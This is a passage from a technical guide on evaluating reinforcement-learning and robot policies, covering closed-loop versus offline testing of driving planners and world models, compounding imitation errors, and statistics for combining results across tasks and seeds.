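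The 20 runs behind each main planner result use only five reward models per set of labels, so they may not be independent. For hard search with 500 program labels on the drawer, Bakshi and Bose give a mean of 504 and a standard error of 74. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 350 to 660. In the extreme case where runs with the same reward model always agree, there are only five independent results, and the interval widens to roughly 90 to 910. The human-label result is much more certain, because its mean of 216, with a standard error of 10, is far below 898 on either calculation. But all five reward models learned from one person's 300 labels, so running more seeds can't show how well another person's labels would work.

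Policy seeds need to vary as well, because a reward model may work only for the policy that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some learned rewards cannot train a new policy from scratch. Evaluating only the original policy would not reveal this. In ordinary training, the labels often come from that policy's attempts, so the reward model may never have been trained on the early mistakes a new policy makes. McKinney and colleagues recommend training new policies on the learned reward as a standard test.

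*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied such a test to hand-written rewards that its method had corrected with preference labels. New policies with new seeds came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, though, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. The study therefore recommends the same amount of training for both.

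## Testing the policy in closed loop

The planner experiments of Bakshi and Bose showed that return can fall a lot even when the offline score is good. Small errors can also compound when a policy acts on its own, which is another reason to test it in closed loop.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy imitates an expert and picks a wrong action at 1% of steps, independently of its earlier errors. Offline tests would show 99% accuracy. In a 200-step episode, the policy makes two errors on average and has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of making none.

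If the policy recovers from each error, two errors cost little. But a stumble may put the ant in a posture that no training episode contains, where the policy may err far more often than 1% of the time. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. Their bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the learned policy, π* is the expert, and J is the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε.

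*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why the total cost grows with the square of the number of steps, T. If the policy never recovers from its first error, that step and every later step have a cost of 1. Step t then has a cost of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and for small ε the expected total over T steps is about εT²/2. The table uses an error rate of 0.1%.

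| Steps in the episode | Expected cost if the policy recovers at once | Expected cost if it never recovers | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

If the policy can't recover from an error, doubling the length of the episode almost quadruples the number of steps lost. With an error rate of 1% per step, the policy would lose an average of 114 steps in a 200-step episode.

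Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that quadratic growth occurs in some problems. One example is a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. If the program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, their formula gives about 76 errors in 200 items when it uses its own previous output instead.

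They also prove a linear bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

In this bound, ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself visits, so low error on the expert's data does not guarantee a small bound. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action never adds more than three steps of cost, an error rate of 1% over 200 steps adds at most six. If one error can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

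To get a low error rate in those states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each state it visited, and the program adds these examples to the data and retrains the policy. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, methods that query an expert in this way do no better than plain imitation.

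*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) discusses robot policies that instead make fewer decisions by carrying out several actions after each one. With ten actions per decision, a 200-step episode has only 20 decisions, and a policy with a 1% error rate per decision makes all 20 without an error 82% of the time. However, the robot can't react to anything new until it finishes the ten actions, and a longer sequence may be harder to get right.

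A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator has already practised in states its own mistakes led to. The problem of unfamiliar states returns when training relies on a reward model or a world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions) fitted to stored data, or when the robot's body changes.

### Running the test

A closed-loop comparison of two training methods can follow six steps.

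1. Freeze each policy's weights and the rule that turns the network's output into actions.
2. Fix the list of scenarios and an episode length that covers the whole task.
3. Start every policy from the same states.
4. Let other agents, such as cars or people, react to what the policy does.
5. Record each failure and its type as well as the return.
6. Repeat the test on policies from many training seeds and average each policy's episodes into one result.

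The rule for choosing actions can matter more than the training method. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), Smolyanskiy and Shock trained a network to imitate people flying the simulated lander. Its average return over 20 episodes was +185.6 when it sampled actions according to its probabilities, but −190.2 when it always took the most probable action. The human pilots had fired the main engine in short bursts, on 42% of steps. A network that has learned to fire with a probability of 55% will fire on every step if it always takes the most probable action.

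Smolyanskiy and Shock also compared a policy trained entirely inside a world model with one trained directly in the simulator, on 100 new episodes.

| Policy | Average return | Returns above 200 | Returns below −100 | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the world model | 189.5 | 70 | 5 | −420 |
| Trained in the simulator | 183.7 | 49 | 1 | −153 |

The interval for the difference in average return runs from −23.6 to 32.2, so average return does not show which policy is better. The first policy lands very well more often. It may also crash badly more often, but five bad crashes against one in 100 episodes could easily be chance. An operator who would lose the vehicle in a crash needs many more episodes to find out whether the first policy is more likely to crash.

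The episode limit was 600 steps for the first policy and 1,000 for the second. With 1,000 steps, the first policy's average rises to 196.6. On the episodes Smolyanskiy and Shock used to choose the two checkpoints, the first policy averaged 217.5 and the second 193.0. Choosing the best checkpoint therefore inflated the first policy's score by 28 points and the second's by only nine, enough to make the first look clearly better.

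How other agents behave can also change the result. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested updated driving planners in a simulator built from recorded traffic. The other vehicles either repeated their recorded movements whatever the planner did, or reacted by following a simple rule for keeping their distance. One update lowered the driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.150 with recorded traffic and by 0.057 with reactive traffic, though the smaller drop could be chance. Another update lowered the score more with reactive traffic, by 0.390 compared with 0.286.

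On *WorkIng* (2026), a set of highway road-work scenarios, two planners had almost the same overall score in closed loop, but one made more progress by driving aggressively and the other broke proportionally fewer rules. Replaying recorded data cannot show this trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

The average can also stay the same while many individual results change. Li and colleagues counted the scenarios that a planner passed just after learning a type of scenario but failed after later updates. Over 12 sequences of updates, one planner lost 116 passes and gained 117. Two seeds of the same method disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios, so some of this turnover is ordinary variation between training runs. The count for an update is therefore informative only when compared with the disagreement between seeds.

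Even a good simulator leaves things out. The planners in the ContinualDrive tests receive a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so the tests cannot reveal errors in recognising those objects. Only vehicles react, all by the same rule, and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. For a walking robot, the simulator may also omit worn joints, overheating motors, soft ground or sensor delays. Supervised trials on the physical system have to cover these omissions, and the simulated test can help choose which policies to try there.

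### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Closed-loop tests of driving are slow, so researchers often score planners on recordings, which they call open-loop evaluation. The traditional score is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that displacement error often fails to measure progress along the route, collision avoidance or recovery from the policy's own mistakes.

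Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, examined a newer offline benchmark, NAVSIM. It takes a planner's path for the next four seconds and checks it against recorded traffic. The score is

collisions × drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

where each term is higher for better driving. They compared it with the driving score of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for driving too slowly. Eight methods had published results on both.

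| Method | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only eight methods, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98. The offline score puts three of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, and all three pairs are among the five methods with the highest offline scores. Within those five, the rank correlation is 0.6. The offline score is therefore less reliable for choosing between two strong planners than the overall correlation suggests.

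SafeDrive ranks third offline and fifth in closed loop. It has the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and Wang and colleagues attribute its drop to excessive caution. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds has little effect on the score. On a full route, the car may miss a green light, wait through the red, collect penalties for slowness and run out of time. They consider this explanation plausible but did not test it.

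Some of the inversions may be noise. Repeating a Bench2Drive evaluation of the same model changes its score by about five points, and most published results come from single runs. If five points is the standard deviation, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of about seven, and the gaps in the three inversions are only six to nine points. The methods also differ in their cameras, networks and training data. Several simpler formulas give the same rank correlation of 0.90, so eight methods are too few to show which offline formula is best.

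Displacement error predicted the closed-loop score much less well. For seven methods, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, though the values they list give about −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1. The method with the smallest error had the second-lowest driving score.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models and found weaker agreement with closed-loop driving than the NAVSIM comparison did. The rank correlation was 0.66 for basic scene recognition, 0.60 for combining information about the scene, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

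### Updates approved offline that drove worse

A team updating a planner already in use wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Li and colleagues simulated such updates by training two planners further on seven scenario types in sequence. They ran each of four training methods three times per planner, with two seeds in one order and once in the reverse order, for 12 runs per planner.

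In six of the 12 runs, the updated PlanTF planner had a lower average displacement error on 5,120 stored samples than the original planner. A release rule based on this error would have approved those six updates, but all six scored lower than the original in closed loop.

| Approved update | Offline error, metres (original 3.56) | Closed-loop score (original 0.528) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, reverse order | 3.37 | 0.364 |
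| Small added layers trained, reverse order | 3.25 | 0.454 |
| Added layers with replay of old data, first seed | 3.03 | 0.454 |
| The same, second seed | 3.03 | 0.428 |
| The same, reverse order | 3.06 | 0.482 |
| Added layers with restricted weight changes, reverse order | 3.36 | 0.510 |

A second offline rule, which scored the planner's first eight-second plan in each closed-loop scenario, also approved six updates, five of which the first rule had approved too. All seven updates approved by either rule scored lower than the original planner on every closed-loop measure, though the loss was statistically clear for only three. With 56 scenarios, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in score only if the change is about 0.17 or more.

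A larger test, on 630 scenarios, supports the overall direction. In all eight main runs, four for PlanTF and four for the other planner, the final planner scored lower than the original. The test compared particular checkpoints, and all the runs for each planner started from the same weights.

None of the 12 PlanTF updates improved closed-loop driving, including the six that the first rule rejected. The experiment therefore shows that an offline rule can approve bad updates, but not how often it would approve good ones. A stricter rule approved an update only if the whole interval for the change in eight-second error showed an improvement. It still approved two updates, and neither had a detectable gain in closed loop.

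### One-step accuracy in world models

A planner that uses a world model predicts the results of many action sequences and carries out the sequence with the best one. Researchers often choose the world model by its one-step accuracy on stored data, which involves no planning. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), Cheung and He tested this practice on a JEPA-type model, which predicts a compressed representation of the next camera image instead of the image itself.

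The researchers took a published model, trained it for five more epochs with three seeds, and tested every checkpoint. In the main task, PushT, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a goal position.

| Further epochs | One-step error (×1,000) | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.34 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 2.27 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 93.6% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 94.2% |
| 4 | 2.03 | 94.7% |
| 5 | 2.01 | 94.7% |

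The first epoch improved both one-step error and planning success. Afterwards the error fell by another 11%, but planning success hardly changed. Across the 15 checkpoints from epochs one to five, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Even if those checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the data are also compatible with a moderate relation. Still, small differences in one-step error can't be used to pick the best of these checkpoints.

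When the block started in a part of the workspace that the training data rarely covered, success rose from 80% before the further training to 89% after one epoch, then levelled off, at 88% after five. There was still room to improve, so the task had not simply become too easy. On another task, moving between two rooms, further training cut the one-step error by 93% but changed planning success by −0.7 points, with an interval of −4.2 to 3.1.

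The planner's randomness changed success rates enough to hide most gains or produce false ones of similar size. Cheung and He ran the unmodified model with three planning seeds and 50 episodes per seed. Its success rate ranged from 84% to 96% on PushT, from 82% to 88% in the two rooms, and from 58% to 84% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The standard deviation on Cube was 13 points, about twice what chance in 50 independent episodes would produce. With one planning seed, a comparison could therefore show a gain of ten points or more between identical models.

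Cheung and He had also designed an extra training objective, which cut the one-step error in the two-room task by 92%. An equal amount of further training without that objective cut the error by 93%. Without this comparison, the new objective would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement.

A broken model can even have a low prediction error, because a JEPA model learns the representation in which its error is measured. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), Min, Li and colleagues report on a version trained without the term that keeps representations of different images apart. The representations collapsed and became very easy to predict, so the error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but closed-loop success fell on every task.

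### Choosing a checkpoint on LunarLander

Smolyanskiy and Shock originally found what looked like a solution to this problem. They trained a world model on 872 landings flown by people and saved it every five epochs. In one run, the return of a planner using the model rose to about 153 near epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving. A new offline measure, which estimates how much the model's reward predictions depend on things that observations can reveal, seemed to track the collapse. Its rank correlation with the return was −0.71.

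They then trained more models, found that the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and withdrew the claim. Collapse also varied between runs, occurring with five of eight training seeds. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. Its average return over the last ten checkpoints was −32 on the first card and +158 on the second.

They next searched for an offline warning sign. From 27 measures they computed 108 summaries and compared each with the closed-loop results of 17 runs. With so many candidates, some will correlate strongly by chance, so they shuffled the results many times to see how large the strongest correlation from chance alone tends to be. None of the 108 exceeded that level. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 in the search, but in 12 new runs its correlations with two measures of collapse were −0.17 and −0.09.

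With 17 runs, the threshold was between 0.76 and 0.88, so a moderately useful predictor could have failed the test. The retest is stronger evidence against the best candidate because its error measure kept improving during collapse in 10 of the 12 new runs.

Every model examined underestimated the penalty for a crash simulated 25 steps ahead. The actual penalty is 100 points, but the models predicted a loss of only seven to ten. This also happened in healthy runs, so it does not explain why some runs collapsed.

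### Errors that change the planner's choice

Offline measures may predict planning better if they ignore errors that don't affect the choice of action. If a model overestimates the cost of every plan by the same amount, its choice of plan doesn't change. Min and colleagues split the prediction error into a part shared by all candidate plans and a part specific to each. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific part gave a better ranking of the plans than correcting only the shared part.

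Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, turned this idea into a bound. Let c_k be the true cost of plan k and ĉ_k its predicted cost. The planner's choice stays the same if every predicted cost is multiplied by a positive number a and increased by b. The error that remains after this adjustment is

u_k = a ĉ_k + b − c_k

If the planner picks plan j and the best plan is k*, then ĉ_j is at most ĉ_k*, and so

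c_j − c_k* ≤ u_k* − u_j ≤ 2 × the largest |u_k|

They call the largest |u_k|, under the best choice of a and b, the decision-relevant residual. The costs here are distances in the model's representation, so a small residual helps only if those distances reflect success at the task.

Lu and colleagues ran 128 candidate plans from each starting state in the simulator. Further training cut the ordinary prediction error by 23% for both one model on PushT and another on Cube, but it cut the residual by 19% on PushT and only 3% on Cube. On new test states, the trained model closed 57% of the gap to the best possible choice on PushT, but only 8% on Cube. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, the improvement in choices had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the residual and 0.61 with the ordinary error. Their preregistered measure, how often the model orders two plans correctly,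 reached 0.73.

They then reduced the residual without changing the training. Their method, decision-aligned selection, scores each plan with three checkpoints from different training seeds. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and penalizes plans on which the checkpoints disagree. Averaging partly cancels errors that only one checkpoint makes. The method chose better plans offline than single checkpoints did in 12 of the 18 combinations.

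On PushT, the offline gain carried over to closed loop. Success rose from 89.6% with single checkpoints to 92.0%, and the interval for the gain was 0.4 to 4.5 points. A single checkpoint given three times as many candidate plans, to match the computation, succeeded only 89.3% of the time.

The average gain over nine preregistered closed-loop comparisons was much smaller, at 0.5 points, with improvements in six. If the method had no effect, six or more of the nine would still improve about a quarter of the time. In closed loop, the PushT model whose choices had improved by 57% of the gap went from 91.0% to 90.0% success, with an interval for the change of −4.7 to 2.3 points. It did finish closer to the goal, so its success rate may already have been too high to show much of the benefit.

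Min and colleagues had the same problem in a study of 72 training runs. On a reaching task, a new objective reduced the plan-specific error by 8.4%, while closed-loop success changed by −2.3 points, with an interval of −8.1 to 3.5.

### What offline tests can decide

Offline tests are useful for finding badly broken policies with little compute. In the ContinualDrive runs of the second planner, Diffusion Planner, four updated policies drove far worse than the original. Their displacement errors rose from 3.0 metres to between 8.4 and 11.2 metres, so an offline check would have caught all four before any simulation. The rank correlation between offline and closed-loop changes was 0.78 over all 12 of that planner's runs, but 0.29 without the four broken ones.

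The limit for rejecting an update because of increased displacement error should be loose. One PlanTF update increased this error by about 1.6 metres on scenarios outside the type the planner was learning, yet raised the closed-loop score on those scenarios by 0.23. Of the 48 scenarios, the planner passed 13 that it had failed before the update, and it still passed every one that it had passed before. A rule that rejected every increase in error would have discarded this update.

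A team can also use offline scores to shorten a long list of candidates if it has checked those scores against closed-loop results for similar policies. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in which offline error was a good predictor of closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not across families. The team needs to repeat the check when the policies change, especially if it has started training them to improve the offline score.

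A good offline score does not prove that a new policy is better than the old one or safe to use. On LunarLander, the offline measures kept improving while the planner failed, so passing the offline check did not rule out collapse. Li and colleagues recommend using offline tests to detect collapse and closed-loop tests to decide whether to release a policy. When computation is limited, running a few closed-loop episodes for each surviving candidate is more useful than adding another offline measure. The chosen method then needs a full test on new training seeds and new scenarios.

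## Combining tasks and reporting the result

A team that compares two training methods on ten tasks gets ten differences, some of which may favor one method and some the other. To make one claim about the methods, the team has to put the returns on a common scale, combine them and calculate an interval. How it does this can change which method ranks higher.

### Putting tasks on one scale

A return of 3,000 is ordinary on HalfCheetah and impossible on MountainCar, so an average of raw returns mostly reflects the tasks with the largest numbers. Researchers usually rescale each return first:

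score = (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

On Atari games, the references are random play and average human play.

The references implicitly weight the tasks. Suppose the low reference is zero on two tasks, where method A returns 200 and 100 and method B returns 100 and 180. With a high reference of 100 on both tasks, A averages 1.5 and B averages 1.4. If the team raises the first task's high reference to 200, A drops to 1.0 and B to 1.15, so B now ranks above A even though no policy has changed.

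A task whose two reference scores are close together can dominate the average. Agarwal and colleagues point to the Atari game James Bond, where two algorithms have normalised scores above 50. In an average over 55 games, that game alone adds more than 0.9, nearly the average an algorithm would get by playing every game at human level. They found a similar problem on Procgen, a set of 16 games, when researchers divided each score by that of the PPO algorithm. They recommend normalising with each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, advise stating each task's weight in any comparison that covers several tasks.

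### Mean, median and interquartile mean

The next table uses invented scores for two methods, with four training runs on each of five tasks.

| Task | Old method, four runs | Mean | New method, four runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 |
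| E | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |

The common summaries disagree about which method is better.

| Summary | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| Median of the task means | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Task E accounts for the whole rise in the mean. The median is the middle task's score, so the complete failures on tasks A and B don't affect it. For the IQM, the team pools all 20 scores, drops the five lowest and the five highest, and averages the other ten. Three of the new method's eight zeros remain after this trimming and pull its IQM below the old method's. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, here 1, where scores above the target count as a shortfall of zero.

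Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM mainly because it is steadier than the median when there are few runs. For the SPR algorithm on the Atari 100k benchmark, the expected median differed by 0.05 between experiments with three runs and experiments with 100, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006. But if the new method had failed only on task A, the IQM would have discarded all four zeros. When a failed run could damage a robot, the mean and a count of failures are safer main results to report.

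### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores instead of one summary. It gives the share of runs that score above each threshold, with equal weight for each task. These are some points on the profiles of the two invented methods.

| Threshold | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 60% |
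| 0.75 | 35% | 45% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |

The curves cross, so neither method is better at every level. The old one reaches a modest score more often than the new one, but a high score less often. One extreme run can move a curve by at most one run's share, 5% here.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of the new method beats a run of the old one on a randomly chosen task. For each task, the program compares every new run with every old run, counts a win as 1 and a tie as 1/2, and takes the average. The five tasks give 0, 0, 0.81, 0.81 and 1, which average to about 53%, close to 50% even though the mean has almost doubled.

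The measure ignores the size of each win, so a method that gains 1% everywhere gets the same probability as one that doubles every score, as long as the runs don't overlap. It is still a useful check on claims of progress. When Agarwal and colleagues applied it to published Procgen results, several claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. UCB-DrAC had a 40% to 50% chance of beating the algorithm it was supposed to improve on.

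### The stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues compute an interval for any of these summaries using a stratified bootstrap with 50,000 resamples. It works like the percentile bootstrap for one task, except that it resamples the runs of each task separately and computes the summary over all the drawn runs. Every resample therefore contains every task, each with its original number of runs.

A coverage test that drew small sets from a pool of 200 runs per game showed that three runs are too few. Percentile intervals for the median and the IQM over 26 games had good coverage from about ten runs per game. Intervals for a single game's mean needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games their coverage was still too low with 30. Percentile intervals also did better than BCa intervals in these tests.

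Intervals from small samples are too narrow for two reasons, and combining tasks corrects only one of them. With 26 tasks, the estimate of the overall spread uses many runs, so the multiplier of 1.96 is nearly right. The standard error still comes out too small, however many tasks there are. The table shows the resulting coverage for a mean, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and vary equally in every task.

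| Runs per task | Coverage for one task | Coverage for the average of 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 30 | 94% | 95% |

### Uncertainty about the choice of tasks

The stratified bootstrap treats the tasks as fixed. Its interval describes what would happen if the team trained new policies on the same tasks, so it leaves out how the result would change with other tasks. If the true gain varies between tasks with standard deviation σ_task, and one run's measured gain varies around it with standard deviation σ_run, the average over M tasks with N runs each has the variance

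Var = σ²_task / M + σ²_run / (M × N)

The stratified bootstrap estimates only the second term. The next table assumes that both standard deviations are 0.3.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Margin for these tasks | Margin for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

If an evaluation has 100 runs on ten tasks, doing ten times as many runs on the same tasks barely reduces the margin of error for a claim about tasks in general. Spreading the original 100 runs over 100 tasks cuts that margin by more than half.

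Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the tasks, 55 Atari games, which made the intervals much wider. This treats the games as a random sample of the tasks of interest. But designers choose benchmark tasks by hand, so even the wider interval is only a rough guide to performance on new tasks.

Variants of a task are a poor substitute for new tasks. LIBERO is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with written instructions, and LIBERO-Plus turns 40 of them into 10,030 variants by changing conditions such as lighting and camera position. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports a standard error below one percentage point for each group of about 2,500 variants. That is reasonable for one checkpoint on those variants, but each group comes from only ten original tasks. If results on variants of the same task have a correlation of just 0.05, 2,500 variants provide only as much information as about 186 independent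 tasks, and the standard error for tasks in general could be as high as 3.7 points.

### Eight comparisons at once

A team may also want to say which tasks the new method helps on. If the method has no effect on any of eight tasks, and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

To keep that chance at or below 5%, Bonferroni's correction requires each p-value to be at most 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported gains. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/8. The team finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. The p-values in this example are invented.

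| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.00625 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.640 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 |

The team would report six gains without correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg, and two with Bonferroni. Bonferroni suits a short list of final claims, each of which must hold on its own. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for promising tasks that the team will test again with new seeds. Its guarantee requires comparisons that are independent or positively related in a particular way, while Bonferroni's holds for any dependence. A single planned claim about the IQM over all eight tasks needs no correction.

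Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests and prefer intervals with effect sizes. But a reader who checks which of eight intervals exclude zero is in effect running eight significance tests. Bonferroni intervals correct for these multiple comparisons by raising the level of each interval to 99.375%, so its endpoints are the 0.3125th and 99.6875th percentiles of the bootstrap distribution.

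Extreme percentiles need more resamples. Min and colleagues made 80 comparisons in their study of planning errors, and correcting for that many leaves only 0.03% of the resamples beyond each end of an interval. They drew 100,000 resamples, so about 31 lie beyond each end, whereas 10,000 would have left about three. They had first seen the pattern on 64 starting states per task and used 256 new ones for the corrected test.

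### What a report must state

The following items let a reader judge a comparison, or repeat the analysis with a different summary.

| What to state | Reason |
|---|---|
| Training runs per method and test episodes per run | Extra episodes can't replace training runs |
| Resampling unit and type of interval | They determine which uncertainty the interval covers |
| Every seed's score | An average can hide failures, and readers need the scores for paired tests |
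| Failed and excluded runs, with the rule for excluding them | Leaving out crashed runs favours the less reliable method |
| Tuning budget for each method | A gain may come from better settings |
| Checkpoint rule | Choosing the best checkpoint favours unstable training |
| Planned and later analyses | A result found by searching needs a test on new seeds |
| Reference scores and task weights | Either can reverse a ranking |
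| Code, settings, software and hardware | Small differences can change the outcome of an episode |
| What the interval does not cover | Readers may otherwise apply the result to new tasks or robots |

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which tests how a robot model responds to corrupted text in its reasoning, is a good example of separating planned from later analyses. The plan, written before the main run, specified one confirmatory test and made the ten tasks the unit of analysis, with each task's result averaged over three seeds and 20 episodes. The study reports another comparison descriptively, with an interval and no test.

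Settings and hardware can affect results. Abuelsamen compared papers on robot hands with their published code and found eight papers whose values differed from those in the code, such as a weight in the reward. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the same policy with the same seeds on two computers with different processors but the same type of graphics card. The simulated states diverged on all ten LIBERO tasks, and on five of them the camera images and the robot's actions also differed.

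The last item in the table can be the most important. On CALVIN, another robot-arm benchmark, a policy called X-VLA completed an average of 4.17 out of five tasks over 1,000 test sequences. When Jiang and colleagues placed the blocks at other positions from the same range as in training, the average fell to 3.14, a drop of 1.03 (interval 0.89 to 1.16). An interval computed from the original positions alone would not have shown this drop.

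A typical results sentence leaves most of these questions open:

> Our method significantly outperforms the baseline (412 ± 15 vs. 380 ± 20).

The 15 and 20 could be standard deviations, standard errors or margins of error, and could come from runs or episodes. A better version, with invented details, would be:

> Across the same 30 training seeds, the new method's final checkpoints averaged a return of 412 and the baseline's averaged 380, with 20 test episodes per checkpoint. The mean paired difference was 32 points (95% percentile bootstrap interval over seed pairs: 5 to 58), and the new method was ahead on 20 of the 30 seeds. These figures include two runs of the new method that failed to learn. Each method had 40 tuning trials on other seeds. This was the only planned comparison. The interval covers randomness in training and testing on this task, but not other tasks or a physical robot.

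It is longer, but a team can put the shared details in a methods section and keep only the difference, the interval and the number of seeds in the sentence itself.

### What published studies report

In Abuelsamen's survey of 113 methods for robot hands, only 70 papers state the number of trials behind a success rate. Of the 89 papers that tested a physical robot, 19 never give a number of trials. The share of papers that report it has risen slightly, from three fifths before 2025 to two thirds since, but the typical number of trials has not grown. Most papers (98 of 113) define success, but no two use the same criterion, so readers can't rank methods by comparing success rates across papers. The survey may have missed some details, so its counts of papers that report them are lower bounds.

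Jiang and colleagues examined claims of a new best result on robot-arm benchmarks. In most cases they had only the two average scores, which are not enough to tell whether a gain is significant, because that also depends on how often the policies disagree on individual episodes. Suppose that on a group of ten LIBERO tasks with 50 episodes each, the old policy succeeds 475 times and the new one 480 times. If the new policy succeeds on five episodes that the old one failed and fails none that the old one completed, the gain is significant in a one-sided test. If it succeeds on 25 that the old one failed but fails 20 that the old one completed, the one-sided p-value is about 0.28.

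They therefore calculated two limits for every claim. A gain below the lower limit would not be significant for any possible set of episode results. A gain at or above the upper limit would be significant for every possible set, and they call such a gain provably significant. In the example, their test gives limits of 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Claims of a new best result that are provably significant |
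|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The other 80% of LIBERO gains may still be real, since many could pass a paired test if the papers reported the result of every episode. Jiang and colleagues also note that fewer teams have reported results on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, which leaves larger gaps between scores. But the test accounts only for luck in the test episodes. A provably significant gain shows that one checkpoint beat another, and the difference may still come from a lucky training seed.

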